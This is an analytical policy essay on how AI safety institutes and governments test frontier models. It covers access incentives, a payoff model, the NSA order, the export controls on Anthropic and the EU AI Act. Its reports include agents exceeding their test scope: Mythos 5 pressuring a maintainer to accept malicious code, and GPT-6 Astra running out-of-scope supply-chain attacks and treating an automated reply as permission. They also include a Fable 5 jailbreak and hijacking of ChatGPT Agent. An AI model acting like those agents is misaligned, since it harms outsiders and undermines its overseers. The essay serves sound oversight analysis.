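No account of the episode mentions a formal order. If the reports are right, a request from the White House was enough to put British access in doubt, because AISI had no legal claim to that access. When asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

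### British plans for compulsory testing

Calls for compulsory powers predate the dispute. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that AISI's approach was failing to give appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. It wanted new statutory powers to replace the voluntary system, and it wanted AISI to work with sector regulators on tests that reflected how people would use a model. According to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*, the institute's report suggested giving regulators the power to scrutinise models and possibly to block the release of those that appear unsafe.

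Compulsory access would address only part of this criticism. An institute with a legal right of access to every model could test them all in a laboratory and still miss a danger that appears when a hospital or bank connects one to its own systems.

The Labour government that took office in 2024 had promised binding regulation of the most powerful models. In a House of Lords debate on the risks of AI systems, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a peer reminded the government of that promise and asked how it would eventually regulate AI. When Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, there was still no law requiring developers to submit models for testing.

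Narayan defended the voluntary system at the hearing that month, mainly by arguing that it worked. Britain had no major developer of its own and no statute, he said, yet it had better access than any other country outside the United States, because AISI's expertise made companies willing to cooperate. He said any new mechanism had to be judged by whether it would preserve that access. He also argued that British law could not contain capable Chinese models that anyone can download, so the country had to strengthen its defences whatever it did about testing.

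On 8 July, before it became public that AI agents had broken out of several tests, he told the Business and Trade Committee that he was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing at some point. News coverage in August presented this as the government's position after those incidents, but eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), published on 6 August, relied on his July evidence rather than on any new concession.

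AISI's failure to get Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing weakened Narayan's main argument, because the institute's expertise had not been enough to secure access. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute reliant on volunteered models "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes him but also points out that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra and that one withheld model might not amount to a policy. Politico's report two weeks later made it less plausible that the decision was a one-off.

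A British statute would not necessarily have secured Mythos 5.1 for testing. The obvious way to compel a foreign developer is to make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, but Anthropic could have ignored that condition because it was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A statute would have more force over a model that a developer wanted to sell to British customers. If Washington still objected to sharing that model, the developer would have to persuade the White House or stay out of the British market, and Britain might lose both the test and the product.

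A law would also have to define what developers must submit. eWeek asks whether a requirement would cover only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. In 122 test runs in late July, AISI gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over 10 of the runs. A test of the same models without those tools could not have revealed most of this behaviour. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow law on frontier AI that leaves details such as thresholds and model access to specialist authorities, which could revise them as the technology changes.

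The government's plans since October have not included compulsory testing. The amendments Narayan announced concern incidents and were still being planned when he described them. In November Byrne's committee called for a bill to supply the missing powers, as the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reported. Burnham has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI advances, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

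On 30 November he told MPs that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One of its aims would be to let independent experts check that developers are managing the risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published the next day, said that he had asked companies to be transparent and was offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can still decline.

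## Would judging lines cost the institutes their access?

A practical argument for keeping AISI and CAISI as advisers starts from the fact that developers can refuse a test. It runs as follows:

1. Developers give the institutes access voluntarily.
2. They do so because testing costs them little.
3. A ruling that a model had crossed a capability line would cost them much more.
4. An institute that issued such rulings would therefore see fewer models.

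If this is right, an institute with the power to judge would have less evidence for its judgments, however competent and fair its staff were.

### What developers lose and gain from testing

Access is voluntary, but a developer that refuses it risks regulation. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported in August that British ministers would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. This gives any single company only a weak reason to cooperate, because a new law would also bind the developers that had cooperated. But there are so few frontier developers that one prominent refusal might be enough to prompt legislation.

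Testing burdens the developer too, because it has to commit staff time, hand over a model it may not have released, and sometimes switch off the filters that block misuse. The developer also relies on the institute to keep the model's actions inside the test, which AISI failed to do in July.

In return, the developer gets skilled work that it doesn't pay for. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's testers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. This is OpenAI's own account of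 a collaboration it wanted to publicise, but the benefit is plausible. Developers may therefore take part because testing benefits them, and an arbiter could offer the same benefit.

How much an adverse judgment burdens a developer depends on its consequences. A ruling that only requires extra safeguards, like those OpenAI adopted for GPT-5.5, is far less of a burden than one that delays a launch for months while competitors go ahead.

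TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reported that OpenAI has called for mandatory safety requirements, including independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop. TechRadar sees some self-interest in this, since rich companies can afford compulsory testing more easily than others. A company can also want a rule for everyone but avoid being the only one judged, because a delay does less damage when its rivals face the same test. OpenAI's position is therefore some evidence that developers would accept an arbiter if the law required it, but weak evidence that they would accept one voluntarily.

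### A model of the developer's choice

A simple model shows how these costs and benefits interact. Suppose that testing brings a developer a benefit *b* and costs it *c*. An adverse line judgment would cost it a further *L*, and the developer puts the chance of such a judgment at *p*. It takes part if

*b* − *c* − *pL* > *r*,

where *r* is its payoff from refusing. The table uses *b* = 10, *c* = 4 and *L* = 40. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Refusing is worth 0 when it carries no penalty, and −5 when it carries a penalty of 5.

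| Chance of an adverse judgment | Payoff from taking part | Choice without a penalty | Choice with a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 − 4 − 0 = 6 | Takes part | Takes part |
| 0.1 | 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 | Takes part | Takes part |
| 0.2 | 10 − 4 − 8 = −2 | Refuses | Takes part |
| 0.3 | 10 − 4 − 12 = −6 | Refuses | Refuses |

Without a penalty, a developer drops out once it estimates the chance of an adverse judgment at above 15 per cent. The penalty raises that threshold to 27.5 per cent.

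The developers most likely to fail are the first to leave. Suppose the four rows represent four developers with one model each, and the institute always judges correctly. On average, 0.6 of the four models will be over the line (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3). Without a penalty, the institute tests only the two safest developers' models, which account for 0.1 of the 0.6. It misses five-sixths of the models over the line, and its published results make the industry look safer than it is. With the penalty, it tests three models and still misses half of those over the line. The penalty would have to exceed 6 to bring in the fourth developer.

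This selection effect requires developers to know roughly how their models would perform. They usually will, because they run their own tests first.

Suspicion can also push developers to grant access. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that nearly every seller will disclose the quality of its goods if it can prove that quality and buyers assume the worst of sellers that stay silent. By the same logic, customers and ministers would treat a developer's refusal as a sign that it expected to fail, so refusing would harm the developer even without a law against it. But this works only if outsiders notice the refusal and find no innocent explanation for it. A developer that can blame a tight schedule or a government restriction avoids much of the suspicion.

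Setting *p* at 0 for an adviser also exaggerates the model's contrast between the two roles, because an adviser can publish a finding that embarrasses a developer or worries its customers. If the developer had a 20 per cent chance of losing 10 from such a finding, taking part would be worth 4. The developer in the third row gets −2 under an arbiter, so adding the judgment lowers the value of taking part by 6. That drop would shrink if the judgment had milder consequences. With *L* at 10 instead of 40, a developer would take part even if it expected to fail half the time.

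### Access after AISI's unwelcome findings

AISI published two findings in 2026 that the developers probably did not welcome. The first, in August, concerned the July tests in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. The agents had internet access and ran without the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its staff were running seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one.

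Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 pressed a maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

These counts are a poor basis for comparing the two models. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI also accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. In its own account, OpenAI mentioned the lack of instructions about internet use but confirmed that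 the prompt had identified the networks the agents could attack.

AISI published the second finding, about GPT-6 Astra, on 28 September. This time it ran the whole test in a simulation, again with the cyber filters off. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that the victims use. Astra completed such an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

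AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The main limitation AISI named is that Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result.

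The finding was awkward because OpenAI had presented Astra as better behaved than its predecessor, Sol. In its system card, OpenAI wrote that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both sets of results could be right, since a model may behave well in everyday programming and badly when told to attack something. In its post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the software security company Socket points out that OpenAI described the independent results in the system card but left them out of its launch announcement. In the announcement, OpenAI reported that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never had.

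OpenAI nevertheless continued to cooperate with AISI. The August report named one of OpenAI's models, and around the end of that month AISI was able to test Astra before its release, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro.

Cooperation also continued after the September finding. On 1 December AISI published results for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with its safeguards disabled, which would have been difficult without OpenAI's help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. It is unclear whether OpenAI supplied GPT-6.2 Astra before or after its release.

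Anthropic's behaviour seems to fit the access argument better, because only weeks after the August report it launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. But the wider interruption that autumn reportedly came from a foreign government's request, not a developer's fear of judgment. ITPro also reported that Anthropic kept the model from every other organisation outside the United States, which it had no need to do if it wanted to punish AISI. Retaliation remains possible, since Anthropic gave no public reason for the restriction.

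Eastern Eye reported in August that AISI had also suspended further testing of Mythos after the incident. But on 23 October, AISI published another study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

These cases count against the claim that developers withdraw as soon as an institute publishes bad news about them. They are weaker evidence about how developers would treat an institute that judged when capability lines were crossed. AISI never ruled that Mythos 5 or Astra had crossed one, and its September finding came out after Astra was already on the market. OpenAI accepted some embarrassment, but it did not have to accept a delay or new restrictions because of AISI's judgment.

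### Pressure to stay on good terms

Access would also continue if an institute softened its findings to keep it. In the model, an institute can win back a reluctant developer by being lenient enough to halve the chance of an adverse judgment from 0.2 to 0.1, which raises the developer's payoff from −2 to 2. The institute would then test as many models as before, but its judgments would be less reliable.

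Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would want to keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes the remark in its coverage of an expert panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The panel recommended that the state consider assigning auditors itself, so that AI companies could not choose who tests them.

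Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, so a displeased developer can't cut their budgets. But they still need developers to want to work with them again. Assigning auditors would not solve that problem for an institute that a developer can turn away.

Secrecy makes any softening hard to detect. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September, says that AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements and discuss their concerns only in private. There are good reasons for such agreements, since testers handle trade secrets and information that could help an attacker. But they also make it harder for outsiders to learn whether a developer saw a draft or asked for changes to it.

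There is no public evidence that a developer weakened either the August or the September finding, and both were damaging enough to make heavy editing unlikely. AISI did attach caveats to the August finding, but the faults in its own test justified most of them. AISI also had its own reputation to protect in that report, which is one reason the outside review it said it intended to arrange with METR would be useful. An institute could also be cautious in ways a published report would not reveal, such as leaving an awkward test out of its programme or sending a worrying result to the developer without ever publishing it.

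### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

American aviation once faced a similar problem. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing the warning to other airlines.

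The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, opened a reporting programme in May 1975. The programme offered pilots limited immunity, but the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences, so they had reason to distrust the offer. The FAA concluded that the programme would work better if another agency received the reports. NASA, which cannot discipline pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976.

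Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers send NASA accounts of errors and near misses. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, look for hazards, and send out warnings. Federal rules bar the FAA from using a report to punish people unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets other conditions, such as having no violation on record in the previous five years.

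The system supports part of the access argument. People disclose more to a body that can't punish them, and the FAA gave up a possible source of evidence to get those disclosures. The closest equivalent in AI would be a confidential channel for reporting near misses inside a developer, such as an agent briefly getting around its restrictions during training. An institute could learn from such reports without using them to judge the developer.

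The comparison is much weaker for tests of a finished model. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but with so few frontier developers, readers could often guess which one a report concerned. NASA also depends on people to describe events that it couldn't otherwise discover, whereas an institute with access to a model can measure the model's abilities directly. And the FAA's waiver covers unintentional violations, while a developer releases a model deliberately.

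The reporting system also works alongside strict regulation. The FAA licenses pilots, certifies aircraft, and can act on evidence it gathers elsewhere. Its promise of leniency is valuable to pilots because it has penalties to waive. AISI and CAISI have no such regulator behind them, so there are few penalties they could promise protection from.

Moving the power to judge to a second body wouldn't alone reproduce NASA's advantage. According to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) proposes that AISI supply technical evidence, ministers decide which risks society should accept, and a separate regulator be able to delay or prohibit a release. A developer would still have reason to fear AISI's tests, because the results could lead to a ban. Pilots are protected because the FAA can't use what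 they tell NASA. A similar rule would defeat the purpose of capability tests, because a regulator needs to know when a model is dangerous.

### Would compulsory access solve the problem?

A law requiring developers to submit their AI models could stop them from avoiding an arbiter by declining a test, but only if the penalty for refusing were larger than the loss they expected from taking part. In the model, a penalty of 5 is too small to bring in the developer with a 30 per cent chance of an adverse judgment. A developer that is certain to fail gets 10 − 4 − 40 = −34 from taking part, so only a penalty above 34 would bring it in. A law with small fines would therefore miss the AI models that an arbiter most needs to see. A ban on releasing untested AI models would be a stronger incentive, as long as the developer wants to release in that country.

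A developer can obey such a law and still make the test less effective. AISI could switch off the developers' cyber filters in July because the developers treated it as a trusted partner. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its testers learn how the product was built before they attacked it. Tests of the newest models also take a long time. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours to take over AISI's well-defended network. If a developer closed access after a few days, or allowed only a few runs at a time, the institute might see the model fail without learning what it could do.

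The payoff model shows why a reluctant developer might choose this course. The developer with a 20 per cent chance of an adverse judgment gets −2 from full cooperation. Suppose that giving the minimum help halves this chance, which cuts the expected loss from 8 to 4. Suppose it also lowers the cost of testing from 4 to 2, and the benefit from 10 to 6, because the testers find fewer flaws to report. The developer's payoff is then 6 − 2 − 4 = 0, so it prefers minimal help to full cooperation, and either to paying the penalty. The institute sees the AI model but misses half of the cases in which it should have ruled against the developer, and the clean result may reassure the public.

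The gap between voluntary and compelled help is smaller than this suggests, because voluntary help is already uneven. AISI reportedly had so little time with Mythos 5 that it produced only interim results. A law could specify much of what testers need, including a version of the model without safeguards, a minimum testing period, technical documents, and staff to answer questions. It would be harder to require an engineer to volunteer that a setting was hiding the model's abilities.

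An arbiter could also put the burden of proof on the developer by treating a model as over the line unless the developer had allowed a proper test. A developer that gave minimal help would then almost certainly receive an adverse judgment, with a payoff of 6 − 2 − 40 = −36, so it would do much better to cooperate fully. But the arbiter would then have to judge the developer's cooperation as well as the model. It would need a published standard of adequate help, or developers could reasonably complain that it was punishing them for the weaknesses of its own tests.

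## Government bodies that already judge a line

Some government bodies already judge AI models, at least in part. In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 told an intelligence agency to decide which models count as dangerously good at hacking. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a separate power that led Anthropic to take a model off the market. In the European Union, the Commission can test models, demand changes and fine developers. AISI and CAISI have none of these powers.

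### How a model becomes a "covered frontier model"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a system for identifying models with advanced cyber abilities. The NSA is the main US signals intelligence agency, and CISA helps defend civilian networks. The three bodies had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but the order does not mention CAISI. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that the order divided testing among several national security organisations and did not give CAISI the central role.

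The system works as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, which means secret tests of how well models can hack.
2. They set a threshold. A model that reaches it qualifies as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
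5. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Government access could begin on 1 September, because the order allows up to 30 days of access before the release to partners. Some summaries, including Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, incorrectly count the 30 days back from the public release. The developer could also offer only one week, or refuse to take part.

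An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony in May. According to Breaking Defense, White House adviser David Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify potential risks. GPT-6 Astra's takeovers of AISI's defended network took a median of 42.6 hours. At that pace, testers could fit only about 17 consecutive runs into 30 days, but they can run many at once with enough computing power and staff.

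The last part of section 3 rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a statute to create such a scheme lawfully anyway, either an existing one, which the order does not rely on, or a new one from Congress. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, so they can still use powers they have under other laws.

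### What the NSA Director decides

The order is unclear about who judges individual models. It tells the agencies to "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered, then says "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", after consulting other officials.

In the earlier sentence, the agencies "determine" only the threshold, so the grammar suggests that the Director decides where the line lies. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* gives the same reading. But Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, thinks the Director makes the final decision on whether a given model crosses the line. Somebody has to make that decision, and the part of the order about developers assigns it only to "the Federal Government".

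The order's wording does not settle whether the Director sets the threshold, judges models against it, or does both. If the Director only sets the threshold, another official, whom the order does not name, judges the models. If the Director only judges models, the agencies set the threshold together. If the Director does both, one official sets a secret threshold and also applies it, which critics of the order dislike. This last arrangement seems the most likely in practice, because the NSA will understand the classified tests best.

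### A label that developers cannot refuse

Christopher Koopman, who runs the technology policy group the Abundance Institute, objected that developers can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". Breaking Defense quotes his complaint that the NSA applies a benchmark developers can neither see nor contest. Under the order, the agencies are also to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its model scored. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold.

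Koopman's objection is strongest for models already on sale, since the NSA can test those without the developer's help. Before release, the NSA would normally need the developer to supply the model. A company that stays out of the programme can therefore delay the label but not prevent it.

The label is binding in that the developer has no say in it, but the order attaches no binding consequence to it. A developer whose model is covered can refuse to give the government access and release the model the next day without penalty under the order. The order also gives the developer no right that a court could enforce, so a company that disputed the label would have to base its challenge on some other law. The NSA may therefore carry out most of the steps in applying a capability line, including judging whether a model has crossed it, while the developer still decides whether to release the model.

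The label could still affect developers indirectly. Ropes & Gray warn that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected standards of care once many companies join, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. After a serious cyber attack, for instance, a victim's lawyers might ask why the developer had released a covered model without offering it for review. The label could also help developers commercially, because the order encourages agencies to help hospitals, banks and utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

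### The case for keeping the threshold secret

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this but gave no details of its contents, and the White House was due to discuss it with companies on 4 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and on 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* said it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

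There is a good argument for classifying the tests. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A developer that knew the exact tasks could also train its model to do badly on them and avoid the label.

This secrecy means outsiders can't tell whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. A developer's engineers may not be able to see the results if they lack security clearance. She also cites news reports, from days after the order, that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

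Secrecy is much easier to justify for the test tasks than for the framework. The government could publish a general description of the threshold, the time allowed for a review and a way to appeal without revealing any attacks. It could also publish how it selects trusted partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) observes that the order provides no criteria for this selection. These partners would gain early access to the most capable models, so a company left off the list would want to know why.

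### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

The government soon showed that it could restrict a model without using the June order. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the government barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States or employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

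A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the directive. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. A government body's judgment therefore directly caused the suspension.

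That judgment concerned a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a prompting method that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

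The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and reported that all of them, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. That would be far more serious, because Anthropic relied on safeguards to keep those abilities from the public.

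Anthropic's comparison is specific, but the company had a strong interest in the result. The comparison also addresses only part of the government's possible concern, because a harmless demonstration can still reveal a weakness that a more skilled attacker could exploit further. However, Anthropic had worked with the US government, AISI and private testers for thousands of hours in total before the launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The public evidence shows that officials had a reason to investigate, but not that they needed to block the model in the meantime.

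CAISI acted more like an adviser in the episode. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that CAISI researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though this is the company's summary of CAISI's view. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but it is unclear whether its tests influenced the department's decision to impose the controls or to lift them.

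Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the Amazon method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more coding requests that were harmless. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Anthropic calls its promises voluntary collaboration, but it made them while the government was deciding whether Anthropic could sell its newest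 model.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying abilities, and the dispute was about whether Fable's safeguards kept users from accessing those abilities. The question was therefore closer to a risk threshold, and the department did not apply a capability line of the kind envisaged in the June order. But no published standard specified how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act.

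Anthropic has since begun drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon method would score low on added ability, based on Anthropic's evidence. A government tester could use the same scale and reach a different score, but the two sides would know which point they disagreed about.

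In its June statement, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that the directive met none of those conditions.

### Requests backed by the threat of controls

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, reports that the government vetted these partners and that OpenAI did not want such a process to become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

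The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the two cases as a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It argues that Anthropic's treatment served as an implicit threat, so OpenAI could not safely refuse. The Center, a think tank often critical of Trump, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review of any such restriction.

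"Licensing" overstates how settled these arrangements were. A licensing system normally requires every company to obtain approval before it sells a product, and no such rule existed. Both cases also came before the agencies had finished the voluntary framework. Axios' *AI+ Government* more accurately describes them as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Still, the practical effect on OpenAI was much the same as that of a licence, since it held back a product for 12 days until the government agreed to a wider release.

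The administration then gave more responsibility back to the companies. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that relies on their own controls, outside auditors and third-party evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this "self-policing" with the government scrutiny planned in June. The Commerce Department kept its power to impose export controls.

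### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission's AI Office powers over models that the NSA order does not provide. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

The Act also starts with a label. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate others. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the condition. The developer can argue that the model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument, so European developers can't refuse the label either. They can, however, read the criteria and ask for a reassessment later. Once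 a model has the label, Article 55 requires its developer to test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

The AI Office can look more closely if it suspects a problem. Suppose independent researchers find that a model on sale in Europe can automate attacks on hospitals:

1. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must give the facts and the reasons for the panel's suspicion. It does not oblige the Commission to act.
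2. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents, including the results of the developer's own safety tests.
3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. The Commission can require access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where that is necessary and appropriate.
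5. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The expert panel therefore advises, the Commission judges, and the AI Office handles the steps in between. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Commission can intervene only in models that developers place on the EU market, so it would have little power over a model offered only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was.

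The Act's standard for intervention is vague. It does not specify how often a model must complete a simulated attack before concern about it becomes "serious and substantiated". AISI's results on "The Last Ones" would be relevant evidence, but the Commission would have to decide what they meant for hospitals and other targets in Europe, and could then order a recall based on that decision. Developers have some protection against misuse of this power, because the Commission must hear a developer before fining it and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

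By early December 2026, these enforcement powers were only four months old, too new for a disputed fine to have gone through both the Commission's procedure and the court, so nobody yet knows how well the Commission's technical judgments would withstand a challenge. Early use of the powers may also be hard to see from outside, because the Act lets the AI Office hold informal talks before it demands information or access.

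### China's filing system

China requires something closer to approval before release, but largely for risks other than dangerous capabilities. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass such a review because it refuses to discuss forbidden political subjects, and regulators would learn little about whether it could break into a company's network.

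## Arguments for separating the assessor from the rule-setter

The EU's AI Act lets independent experts issue warnings but leaves the judgment to the Commission. Under the American order of June 2026, the Director of the NSA may set the threshold for dangerous models and decide which models reach it. Critics of that arrangement want to split the work between an assessor, which designs and runs the tests, and a rule-setter, which sets the capability line and decides what happens when a model crosses it.

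Supporters of separation rely on four premises. First, how much risk to accept is a political choice, so someone accountable should make it. Second, a body responsible for a capability line has a stake in what its own tests show. Third, outsiders can check findings more easily when one body produces them and another uses them. Fourth, the benefits of separation outweigh its drawbacks.

### The American reports of 1983 and 2009

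The idea comes from a dispute over chemicals in the 1970s. US agencies were restricting substances largely on the evidence of animal tests, and manufacturers accused them of shaping the science to fit decisions they had already made. Congress asked for a study of how agencies should organise this work. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published it in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known to specialists as the Red Book.

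The council's committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment means estimating a danger in four steps: determining whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and how large the overall risk is. Risk management means deciding what to do by weighing that estimate against cost, feasibility and public values. Running "The Last Ones" on a new AI model is part of assessment, while deciding how many completed attacks are too many is part of management.

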